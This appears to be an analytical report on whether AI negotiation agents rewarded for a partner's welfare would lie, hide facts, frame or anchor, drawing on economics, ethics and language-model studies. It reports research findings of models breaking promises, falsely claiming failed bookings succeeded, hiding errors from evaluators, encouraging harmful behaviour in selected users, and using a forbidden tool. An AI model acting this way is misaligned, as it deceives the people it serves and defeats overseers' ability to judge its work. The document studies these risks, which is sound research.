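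A partner who believes a kind lie may have no reason to prefer honesty. In the example, patients who take the doctor at her word have an average utility of 6.08, compared with 5 under full honesty, because the total includes the utility they get from false hope. Kőszegi finds more generally that naive listeners do better than sophisticated ones and that binding the adviser never helps naive listeners. An agent rewarded for the total welfare of trusting partners therefore has reason to lie and to prevent them from finding out. Concern for its reputation would give it another reason to hide the lies, but not necessarily a reason to stop lying.

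### How people react to well-meant lies

Feelings about the news are only part of the partner's welfare, because people also care about having been lied to. *Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) reports seven studies with 2,260 participants. In one design, described in Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*, the sender reported something unrelated, such as a coin toss. If the sender told the truth, the receiver got a ticket for a $10 lottery that day. If the sender lied, the receiver got a ticket for a $30 lottery three months later. Whether the lie helped depended on how patient the receiver was, which the sender had to guess. In a comparison condition, lying earned the receiver two $10 tickets instead of one, so the sender didn't have to guess whether it helped.

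Receivers appreciated lies that were clearly beneficial, but they punished paternalistic liars, judged them less moral than people who told the truth, and were less satisfied with the outcome. Lupoli and colleagues found that receivers objected because they doubted that the liar meant well, felt that the lie violated their autonomy, and thought that the liar had misjudged what they wanted. They objected even when the lie brought them the outcome they preferred. Explaining the liar's good intentions only partly reduced these reactions.

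In the two-offer example, a reward based only on the chosen offer would miss this resentment. Adding resentment to the reward does not always remove the incentive to lie. An agent that is 80% sure about X expects the lie to gain the partner 1.4 points. If the partner would lose 4 points to resentment on discovering the lie, lying still raises the expected reward as long as the chance of discovery is below 35%. The agent can keep the chance that low by lying less or by lying more carefully.

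However, *Prosocial Lies* reports four studies in which lies told to help others increased trust, measured by how much money people were willing to pass to another player. This is compatible with the results of Lupoli and colleagues if the benefit of those lies was obvious. Chicago Booth's account also suggests asking people beforehand what they want. A doctor who softens a prognosis is guessing at the patient's wishes unless the patient has already asked her to soften bad news. A negotiation agent could likewise ask its partner whether to filter out offers the agent considers bad.

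### How often people tell white lies

In *White lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2012) measured how willing people are to tell lies that help someone else. A sender learned the result of a die roll and reported a number to a receiver, who then guessed the roll without knowing how the guess would affect the payments. A correct guess paid each of them $20. A wrong guess changed both payments by amounts that varied between versions of the experiment. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* (2020), a review of such experiments, gives the rates of lying in two studies.

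| Sender's gain from a wrong guess | Receiver's gain | Lied, study 1 | Lied, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$10 | +$10 | 65% | 76% |
| +$1 | +$10 | 49% | 66% |
| −$1 | +$10 | 33% | 43% |
| +$1 | −$5 | 37% | 52% |

An agent rewarded only for the receiver's payment would always lie in the top three versions if it expected the receiver to believe it, and would never lie in the last. Many people told the truth even when lying would have given both players $10 more. Erat and Gneezy took this as evidence that some people dislike lying whatever the consequences.

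Some of the truth-tellers may have been trying to get the higher payment for both players. In *Who never tells a lie?*, Vanberg repeated the version in which both players gain $10, using euros, and found that 32 of 106 senders told the truth. But 24 of those 32 expected the receiver not to follow their message, so telling the truth would lead to the wrong guess, which paid more. Vanberg estimates that at most 16% of participants had a pure aversion to lying. In a new experiment with 36 people, both players knew that they would always receive equal payments, and every sender lied in every round in which a wrong guess paid more.

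The dispute continues. The review also reports new experiments in the UK and China, in which people scored another participant's guesses about private coin tosses. Most exaggerated the score only slightly, even when a higher score would have earned both of them more money. They were about as reluctant to exaggerate then as when the lie would have cost the other person money.

### May one lie for someone's good?

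Philosophers disagree about whether a good purpose can justify a lie. Absolutists such as Augustine, Aquinas and Kant held that lying is never justified. Most others accept some lies, and the standard example is lying to a murderer who asks where the intended victim is. Stokke asks whether lies told for the listener's own good are harder to justify than the lie to the murderer.

One reason to think so is that they interfere with a person's control over their own life, whereas the murderer's plans concern someone else's. The philosopher Thomas Hill argues that people have a right to make their own decisions about matters that deeply affect them, and that others may override this right only for serious reasons, such as averting a major disaster. On this view, the lie about the sleeping pills may be permissible, but the lie about the roommate's ex is not.

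Others think the stakes explain the difference. In their view, a serious enough harm can outweigh the duty not to lie, and a bad relationship is less serious than a suicide. Act consequentialists, who judge each act by its results, go further and have no special objection to paternalistic lies. They can point to the widow, who is spared pain and has no decision to make. They are cautious about such lies because of the side effects. John Stuart Mill warned that lying makes the liar less honest and weakens trust, and R. M. Hare warned that people easily overlook a lie's indirect harms.

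An agent rewarded only for its partner's result is a narrow kind of act consequentialist. It ignores Mill's side effects unless the designer includes them in the reward, and if it is overconfident, it faces a version of Hare's problem. For example, if it thinks it has a 30% chance of being wrong about X when the true figure is 80%, it will lie to steer its partner to Y, even though X is worth 5.4 on average and Y only 5.

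A designer could subtract a penalty of *a* points for every lie that interferes with the partner's autonomy. In the two-offer example, the agent would then gain from lying only if *q* is below (2 − *a*)/3. A penalty of 1 would require the agent to be more than two thirds sure, and a penalty of 2 would rule out this lie entirely. The agent could still gain from a lie that prevents a much greater harm, which is how a duty that can be outweighed is supposed to work. An absolute ban would need a rule that no amount of welfare can override.

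Measuring false beliefs would miss some lies. Stokke imagines an employee who asks for a cigarette break. His manager thinks he should not smoke and replies that there is no time, although both know there is plenty. The manager has lied for the employee's good and taken away his choice without deceiving anyone.

### Tests on language models

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in six games. The researchers assigned each model a public promise about what it would do, then let it choose privately. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios, and most broken promises served the model's own interest. The researchers counted a broken promise as altruistic if it helped the group without benefiting the model. But four of the six games offered no opportunity for this, so a low number of altruistic cases would partly reflect the choice of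 games.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) studies a case closer to that of Kőszegi's adviser. It gives language models a polite-speech task and fits a cognitive model, originally developed for people, in which a speaker balances being informative against sparing the listener's feelings. The speaker also considers which balance the listener will think it has struck. The fitted model can be used to estimate the weight a language model puts on feelings relative to information, which is much like the w in Kőszegi's formula.

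*TactfulToM* (2025) tests whether models understand the white lies that characters tell in social situations. It does not settle whether models should learn to tell such lies or only to recognise them. None of these studies rewarded a model for its partner's welfare and then counted the lies it told on the partner's behalf. The prediction that such training would produce paternalistic lies is therefore based on reasoning about incentives, and nobody has yet measured how often a trained negotiator would tell them.

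## Does a shared goal stop selective disclosure and framing?

An agent that wants its partner to do well can still have reason to lie. It can also steer the partner with true statements by choosing which facts to reveal or how to word them. Whether such steering serves the agent's goal depends on how closely that goal matches the partner's and how well the partner handles information.

### When telling everything is best

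In the simplest case, a well-meaning agent gains nothing by holding facts back. *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2015) traces this to the statistician David Blackwell's 1953 result that a better-informed person makes better decisions. Suppose the partner again chooses between the book, worth 5 points to it, and the ball, which is equally likely to be worth 7 because a famous player signed it or 3 because none did. Only the agent can see the ball. Without information, the partner expects 5 points from either item. If the agent tells the truth, the partner takes the ball when it is signed and the book when it isn't, and averages 6 points.

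One source of information is poorer than another if someone with the richer source could produce the poorer one by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the facts. A partner with the richer source can do this and then choose as it would have with the poorer one, so it does at least as well.

The argument holds only if the partner reasons perfectly and cares only about the outcome. For full disclosure to be the agent's best policy, the agent must also want exactly what the partner wants, and an agent rewarded for the joint total does not. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the ball is signed, and the agent gets whichever item the partner leaves. The agent values the book at 6 and the ball at 0.

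| | Partner's average score | Average joint total |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tells the truth | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| Agent says nothing, and the partner takes the ball | 5.4 | 11.4 |

When the agent stays silent, the partner loses 0.8 points and the agent's reward rises by 1.6. With a partner weight of λ, silence, like a lie, raises the agent's reward if the agent's own gain exceeds λ times the partner's loss. The same is true of paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) found in *Artful Paltering* that negotiators who palter are likely to claim more value than those who tell the truth, but run a greater risk of ending without a deal and damaging their reputations.

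### Why a loyal assistant might hide something

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI assistant that fully shares a person's goal would ever keep information from them. In their model, the person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Each may see things the other cannot. An action counts as observation interference if it gives the person poorer information, in Blackwell's sense, than another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward.

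Often the assistant has no reason to interfere with what the person sees. In one example, it installs a software package called CUDA on a remote machine where logging is switched off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so the person would not run it. If the assistant switches logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a success and averages half a point. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, even though this reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing the person doesn't, at least one optimal pair of strategies for the two involves no interference.

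An assistant that shares the person's goal can still have a reason to withhold information when it knows something the person doesn't. Suppose the person asks which of ten CUDA versions are available. Only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software, and it can only remove entries from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a person who sees all four has a 25% chance of choosing correctly. If the assistant removes the other three, the person will choose correctly. In every optimal pair of strategies for this game, the assistant hides available versions.

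Whether the shorter list is less informative depends on what the person knows about the assistant. If the person knows only that the assistant has removed some entries, the removals may have been random, and the list is just missing information. But if the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can tell that every version left is compatible, which the full list would not show. In Emmons and colleagues' terms, the assistant then interferes at the level of the action but not the policy. They prove that every such game has an optimal pair of strategies without policy-level interference, so it is never necessary.

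The assistant has to filter the list because it cannot say which version works. If it had a free channel that could carry everything it knew, some optimal pair of strategies would involve no interference, and the person could take what they saw at face value. A negotiation agent usually has such a channel because it can talk. But Emmons and colleagues expect interference to remain relevant even then, because messages take time and effort to read and people sometimes misunderstand them.

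An assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. In another example, the assistant will later choose a computer for the person, but doesn't know whether they prefer one built around graphics chips or ordinary processors. Choosing the right type is worth 10 points. For now, the person is choosing between two ordinary machines with different brands of processor, and getting their favourite brand is worth 1 point. If the assistant doesn't interfere, the person picks their favourite, but the assistant learns nothing useful and later guesses right half the time, for an average total of 1 + 5 = 6. If the assistant instead makes one machine look like a graphics machine, it learns from the person's choice which type they prefer. The person then gets their favourite brand only half the time, but the average total rises to 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

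A negotiation agent could likewise ask its partner to choose between two offers when only one is available, in order to learn which the partner prefers. Letting the assistant send messages does not remove this motive, because the person has the missing information. Emmons and colleagues prove that two-way communication removes the need to interfere, since the person can then state the preference directly. In a negotiation, however, the partner may not want to reveal its preferences.

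### The long manual and the short summary

Blackwell's argument also assumes that the partner never makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues relax this assumption with a standard model of imperfect choice, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × the option's value). At β = 0 the partner chooses at random, and as β rises, the partner chooses the best option more often.

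In one example, a person must run a command with one of two settings. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 7 or 1, with equal probability. The assistant can show a long manual that gives the exact values, or a short summary that identifies the right setting but not its value.

At β = 1, a person who reads the manual chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the right setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. The average result is 0.5 × 7 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.731, or about 3.86. A person who reads the summary knows only that the right setting is worth 4 on average, so they choose it 98.2% of the time, for an average of 4 × 0.982, or about 3.93. The summary does better because the person never learns when the choice hardly matters, and so does not become careless.

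| β | Full manual | Short summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The manual is better for people who choose less reliably, and the two options break even at a β just under 0.8. This result depends entirely on the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The calculation leaves out the manual's length and difficulty, which are why one would expect a summary to help an error-prone reader most. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a negotiation agent should shorten a forty-page contract.

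Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two attributes, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person saw one attribute of every product, and the assistant saw the other attribute of some products. The assistant could only hide products, and the person then chose from the rest using the attribute they saw. The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

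When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which effectively made the choice for them. When the person chose more reliably, hiding products still conveyed what the assistant knew but also wasted what the person knew. An assistant with no private information did worse with each product it hid, while one that knew more had more reason to hide products.

Suppose a person always picks the product that looks best to them, and an assistant sees its own attribute for all five products. If the assistant hides nothing, the chosen product is worth 1.33 on average. Hiding the two or three products that look worst to the assistant raises the average to 1.42, but hiding four lowers it to 1.33 again. Honestly reporting what it saw would beat the best filter, with an average of 1.48, provided the person could use the information to pick the best product.

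### Does the partner know the policy?

Someone who knows how an assistant filters information can allow for it. Emmons and colleagues show that this interference then leaves the person less certain but with calibrated beliefs, so about 70% of the things they consider 70% likely are true. The researchers therefore call it "interference" rather than "deception". The person doesn't need to know the assistant's exact policy, as long as they have accurate expectations about which policies it might follow.

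Sobel's definition is stricter. The summary leaves the person thinking the right setting is equally likely to be worth 7 or 1, when they would have learned which from the manual. The summary is therefore deceptive in Sobel's sense, even though the person's beliefs are calibrated and their choices improve.

A partner who meets a negotiation agent only once probably doesn't know how it decides which options to show. If the partner takes a filtered list at face value, they will wrongly conclude that the missing options are unavailable. That error is harmless when the agent has removed only useless options. It matters more when the agent shows two of five possible deals, because the partner may stop looking for the other three.

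In theory, a suspicious partner can protect itself by treating silence as bad news, as patients do in Kőszegi's model when they know the doctor has a test result. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes that this protection is incomplete if disclosure is costly, because the informed side then withholds more than just the worst news.

People are less suspicious than this theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they received repeated feedback. The guarantee of calibrated beliefs may therefore fail for partners with little experience of the agent, who need it most.

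### Partners who would rather not know

Blackwell's result also assumes that information matters only because it improves decisions. Lipnowski and Mathevet study people for whom knowing something can itself be pleasant or unpleasant. Their well-meaning adviser commits in advance to what to reveal in each situation, unlike Kőszegi's doctor, who decides case by case.

Disliking information is different from being better off without it. A lecturer who can no longer edit his slides may not want to hear about their typos, because knowing would only distract him. If he could still correct them, he would want to know, even if the news was unpleasant.

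One of their examples makes the trade-off exact. Someone who thinks a claim is true with probability p has to guess whether it is, and loses the square of the error. Their best guess is p itself, which gives an average loss of p(1 − p). Suppose they also like uncertainty, and get k times p(1 − p) from it. Their total utility is then

(k − 1) × p(1 − p).

If k is above 1, uncertainty is good overall for the person being advised, and the adviser should say nothing. If k is below 1, the adviser should tell them everything. Lipnowski and Mathevet reach a similar all-or-nothing answer for people who find it uncomfortable to change their minds.

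An agent may also have reason to withhold information to spare its partner temptation. Suppose the partner has good reason to decline an expensive upgrade, whatever it is like. The upgrade is equally likely to be splendid, which would tempt the partner with a strength of 4, or dull, which would repel it with the same strength. If the partner doesn't know which it is, it feels no pull on average and has nothing to resist. If it knows, it has to resist a pull of 4 half the time, which takes 2 points of self-control on average and doesn't change its decision. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018), in the published version of their paper, conclude that a person suffering from temptation "should not know what he is missing".

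A reward based on the partner's score in the deal does not include the effort of resisting, because the partner declines the upgrade either way. The agent would have a reason to spare the partner that effort only if the designer counted it as part of the partner's welfare.

Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that an adviser can simply recommend an action to people who dislike information but need it to decide well. A negotiation agent might say "take the second offer" without describing what is wrong with the first. But the best recommendation is not always accurate. If a patient wants to hear good news but not bad, the best policy sometimes has the doctor recommend drastic measures, such as never smoking again, even though the patient is healthy. The doctor recommends no treatment only when the patient is healthy, so that this recommendation is very good news.

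### Anchors and opening offers

Two framings of the same facts carry the same information, so a perfect reasoner would respond to both the same way, and choosing one over the other is not observation interference.

An anchor is a number, such as a high opening price, that shifts later judgements towards it. *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) reports a bargaining experiment in which people's first offers predicted both the chance of agreement and the shares they agreed on. Negotiators faced a trade-off between a better chance of agreement and a larger share.

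Language models are also susceptible. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, simulated 322 negotiations per condition over goods from an online marketplace. They told some sellers to open above their target price, and warned some buyers about this tactic. Buyers scored 1 for getting their target price, 0 for paying their maximum acceptable price, and less than 0 for paying more.

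| Model on both sides | No anchor | Anchor | Anchor, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |

Warning the buyers recovered only part of the loss. A buyer that knows the agent's policy can therefore still be harmed by it, unlike the ideal reasoner in Blackwell's result. Longer reasoning helped more. QwQ, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.29 without an anchor, 0.04 with one, and 0.30 when warned.

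Some buyers were more satisfied after paying more. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,550 and the buyer paid $2,150. With an opening price of $2,750, the buyer paid $2,450 but rated the process and the relationship more highly. Takenami and colleagues suggest that buyers experience the seller's concession from a high opening price as a success. A designer who measured the partner's welfare by its reported satisfaction could end up rewarding the agent for opening high.

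Opening numbers also matter in newer experiments. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate ten terms of a car purchase. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was closely related to the first price proposed, and only weakly to how much either side cared about price. Telling a model the other side's priorities did not reliably help it. When only the seller had this information, the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell.

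*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports a similar pattern for buyers using the TMI method. As a percentage of the listing price, their opening offers were 3.7 points lower than a comparison group's. They then conceded more, but the prices they agreed on were still about 2 points lower, roughly half the initial difference. Who makes the first offer can also matter. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), cameras sold for less on average when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did.

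The split can depend much more on how patient each side is than on who makes the first offer. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, in which delay reduced the value of a deal. How patient each side was told to be accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's factors explained. Who proposed first, the models' capability and the type of buyer together accounted for the other 10%.

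The anchor in the apartment example moved $300 from the buyer to the seller. Like a lie about price, it would increase a selling agent's reward at any partner weight below 1. At a weight of 1, the agent is rewarded for the joint total and has no reason to avoid the anchor unless it might prevent a deal. Above 1, the agent has reason to anchor in the buyer's favour.

### Gains, losses and the partner's decision

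Describing the same result as a gain or a loss can also change a model's behaviour, though not consistently. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), another trader asked a language-model trading agent to make trades that could cause losses for clients. The agent went along 25% of the time when the requests were framed in terms of losses and 10% of the time when they were framed in terms of gains. The difference was mostly in the early requests, but every run used the same order, so the later requests may have been harder to agree to.

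*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested similar framings on language models bidding in second-price auctions, where bidding one's true value is optimal. The models already bid an average of 2.67 below their true value. Describing payments as losses widened the gap to 3.44, while describing outcomes as gains had small and inconsistent effects. Explaining how the payoffs worked helped more than any change of framing.

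Framing affects a reward computed from the two scores only if it changes the deal. In case 2 of the running example, the agent can describe the deal by mentioning either the ball that its partner keeps or the seven points that its partner gives up. If the partner accepts either way, the agent scores 10 and the partner 3, so the reward is the same.

Suppose the partner accepts 90% of the time after the first sentence and 60% after the second, and both sides score zero if it refuses. The first sentence then raises the partner's average score from 1.8 to 2.7 and the joint total from 7.8 to 11.7. The agent therefore has reason to choose the more persuasive wording whatever weight it gives its partner's score, even if it cares only about that score.

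The preferred wording can change if refusing might lead to a better offer. Suppose a partner who refuses has some chance of getting both the book and the ball, worth 8 points, and otherwise gets nothing. Refusing is better for the partner on average if that chance is above 37.5%. An agent that cares only about its partner would then choose the sentence about giving up seven points, to make a refusal more likely. An agent rewarded for the joint total would still choose the sentence about keeping the ball, because the new division would total only 12 points, compared with 13 for the current one.

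## What changes when the partner's welfare has to be inferred?

Most of the reward formulas so far use the partner's true score. With a real partner, the training program has to use a proxy, such as what the partner says it wants, whether it accepts or likes the deal, or a model's estimate of its preferences. The agent can then earn more reward by raising the proxy, even if the partner ends up worse off.

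### How each proxy can mislead

In case 1 of the running example, the agent's true values for the book, hat and ball are 4, 6 and 0, and the partner's are 5, 2 and 3. If both are honest, the partner gets the book and the ball, and the joint total is 14. Suppose the designer rewards the agent for its own true score plus the partner's stated score, and the agent talks the partner into stating values of 1, 1 and 8. The agent then gets the book and the hat without misstating its own values.

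| Partner states | Agent's score | Partner's stated score | Recorded reward | Partner's true score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 3 (true) | 6 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| 1, 1, 8 | 10 | 8 | 18 | 3 | 13 |

A higher partner weight would not discourage this. The partner's stated score is 8 in both rows, so the agent gains 4 points of reward at any weight. An agent rewarded only for the partner's stated score could gain by getting the partner to state 0, 0, 10, because the stated score would then be 10 for a ball actually worth 3. Groves payments have the same weakness, because they assume that the agent can't influence what the partner states.

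Acceptance is even weaker evidence of welfare, because it suggests only that the partner expected to do better with the deal than without one. A failed negotiation earns no points in this game, so a sensible partner would accept 3 points as readily as 8, and a reward for acceptance would be the same in both cases. Satisfaction ratings can distinguish the two deals, but they also depend on what the partner expected and what it knows.

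A model that infers preferences from behaviour can misjudge the preferences of a partner who has false beliefs. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to two possibilities: either the book is worth 5 points to the partner and the ball 3, or the book is worth 1 and the ball 8. It also assumes that a partner choosing between the two asks for the one it values more 90% of the time. If the partner asks for the ball, the model assigns 90% probability to the second possibility and estimates that the ball is worth 7.5 points. But the partner may have asked for the ball only because the agent falsely said that the book was damaged.

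### Misleading the partner, changing its wants and steering its words

The agent could get the partner to state 1, 1, 8 in at least three ways:

- It could mislead the partner about the items, for instance by saying that a famous player signed the ball. The partner would report its preferences sincerely but on the basis of a false belief.
- It could change what the partner wants. A long conversation about collecting might leave the partner genuinely keener on the ball, even if everything the agent said was true.
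- It could steer what the partner says by claiming that the deal rule favours people who put most of their points on one item. The partner would still want the book most, but would misstate its values as a tactic.

The recorded reward is 18 in all three cases. If the agent lied about the ball or gave bad tactical advice, the true total is 13. If the partner's preferences really changed, the total depends on which set of values the designer uses.

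| Partner's values | Joint total without persuasion | Joint total after persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 5, 2, 3 | 6 + 8 = 14 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| New: 1, 1, 8 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 10 + 8 = 18 |

The recorded total rises from 14 to 18 partly because the first figure uses the original values and the second uses the new ones. The partner's score falls by either set of values, from 8 to 3 by the original and from 9 to 8 by the new. The agent gains 4 points either way.

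### Which preferences should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to evaluate a system that can change what people want. One way is to score each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. In the paper's example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 by Bob's original preferences, but it also makes him want to see more, and each later exposure scores +100 by his new preferences. The system therefore gains from changing Bob's preferences if the interaction lasts more than two rounds.

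Judging everything by the person's final preferences gives the system even more freedom, because the original preferences no longer count. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary training on human feedback similar, since people judge a response after it could have influenced them.

Using only Bob's initial preferences would protect him, but it can also hold people to preferences they would otherwise give up. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have an incentive to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changed his mind. Using initial preferences can also lead to harmful influence. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

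The strictest standard requires that the system's behaviour be at least as good as doing nothing, according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

In a negotiation, the strict standard depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means no deal, both sides would score zero, so the deal reached after persuasion passes easily. If it means the deal they would have reached without persuasion, the deal reached after persuasion fails, because it leaves the partner worse off by both its original and its new values. The second baseline protects the partner better, but the designer must know what would have happened without the persuasion.

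The scores also can't show whether a change of mind was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical example can seem objectionable or desirable depending on the story attached to it. A partner might come to prefer the ball after a patient explanation or after an hour of pressure, and the scores would be identical in both cases.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

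The closest evidence about trained agents comes from assistants rather than negotiators. Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate an assistant's behaviour, and developers train a program to predict those judgements. They then reward the assistant when the predicted judgement is favourable.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when the people giving feedback see only part of what the assistant did. They fill in the rest with their own beliefs and judge how good the behaviour seems. The average apparent quality of the assistant's behaviour is

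apparent quality = true quality + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Suppose training finds the behaviour that looks best to a human evaluator, but another available behaviour is better. The chosen behaviour can look better only if the evaluator overestimates it more, or underestimates it less, than the other one. Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, meaning that the agent sacrifices real quality to make a good impression. They prove that at least one must occur in this situation if the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

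In one example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the log is empty, the user doesn't know whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. The less the user suspects a hidden failure, the more the assistant gains from hiding errors. In an example of overjustification, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a sceptical user suspects that the assistant skipped it. The assistant then produces a long log that the user would rather not read.

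A negotiation agent could inflate a deal's apparent value by concealing a delivery problem, or overjustify the deal by spending too much on proving that it is good. Suppose a deal is worth 8 points to the partner but looks like it is worth 6. An inspection certificate would make the true value visible but cost the partner 1 point. It would raise the apparent value from 6 to 7 while lowering the true value from 8 to 7. Negotiation also offers more opportunities for deception than Lang and colleagues' model, which excludes cases where the assistant itself tells people how things turned out.

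The training program can partly correct for the problem if it has information about what people saw and what they would infer from it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated tests. Standard training never found the best behaviour, and the corrected version found it in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, people's feedback was the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden errors, because a successful installation looked the same either way. Similarly, a negotiation partner's ratings cannot reflect a defect that the partner has no way to notice.

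### Learning to win approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and repeatedly reinforced responses that received approval and discouraged ones that received disapproval.

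The task closest to negotiation was booking travel. The booking tool always failed, but the user could not see this and tended to give poor feedback when the assistant mentioned an error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not tried to book, or to question whether the user should travel. A negotiation agent rewarded for satisfaction could likewise hide that it can't give a partner what they asked for, or persuade them to stop wanting it.

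In a therapy task, some users approved when the assistant encouraged harmful behaviour such as substance abuse. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the assistant learned to recognise them from the conversation and encouraged only them, while giving the others appropriate advice. In a negotiation, this kind of selective harm would barely show in the partners' average score. If an agent took 5 points from each of the most easily pleased 2% of its partners, the average would fall by only 0.1 points.

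Adding ordinary safety examples did little to fix these problems, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful behaviour.

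When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning in the therapy task, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but it shows that training on approval can produce paternalistic justifications without benefiting the user.

The experiment shows what can happen if users reward bad behaviour, but not how often real users do so. Developers are interested in using this kind of signal. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training a model directly on users' follow-up messages, treating a complaint or correction as evidence against the response before it. An agent that kept its partner from noticing a problem would avoid the complaint. Hidden conduct also remains a problem in newer models. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially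 Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training on results alone raised a search agent's use of a forbidden tool from under 1% of tasks to nearly all of them.

### Asking again after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested whether later feedback produces better advice from assistants that recommend products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the assistant knew the features of three products. The customer could not see those features and had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying a product that did not meet the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the highest score was 1.

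The researchers trained some assistants on ratings given right after the conversation, and others on ratings given after the customer had learned something about how the purchase turned out. A language model played the customers during training. With immediate ratings, a Llama-2-7B assistant earned mostly top marks, but its customers' average score was −0.71. With later ratings, the customers' average score was 0.18. In one conversation, the first assistant falsely said that two products had 8K resolution, while the second said that none did.

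Liang and colleagues then tested assistants based on the newer Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Participants rated the service twice, and buyers learned between the ratings whether the product met their requirement. They could then return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
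| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differed, so they would have been a poor guide to which assistant served people better. This is strong evidence against measuring a partner's welfare by its satisfaction at the moment of agreement. However, the assistants had no stake in the purchase, and a selling agent that profited from the price would have an additional reason to mislead.

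During training, Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate each outcome instead of waiting for the real one. They kept the assistant's claims from influencing the simulation, so the simulation can be inaccurate without giving the assistant a reason to distort what it tells the customer. The average score was still 0.12 when they used the small assistant's own model for the simulation.

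Feedback after the outcome misses some harms. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not discover that the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. An agent that discouraged good deals, as the booking assistant did, could therefore go undetected. The method also assumes that people's preferences stay fixed. It can correct a false belief about a product, but if the assistant changes what people want, their later ratings will reflect their new preferences.

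### When the partner exaggerates

An agent that trusts its partner's statements also gives the partner a reason to exaggerate. In case 2, the partner's bluff of 7, 0, 3 wins it the book and cuts the agent's own score from 10 to 4. But if the agent's reward includes the partner's stated score, the bluff raises that reward from 13 to 14, even though it lowers the true joint total. The agent would have reason to encourage the exaggeration at its owner's expense.

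Which lies help the partner depends on how the agent is rewarded. If the agent maximises the joint total, the partner can gain by exaggerating how much it values an item. If the agent tries to equalise the two scores, the partner can gain by understating how much it gets out of the deal.

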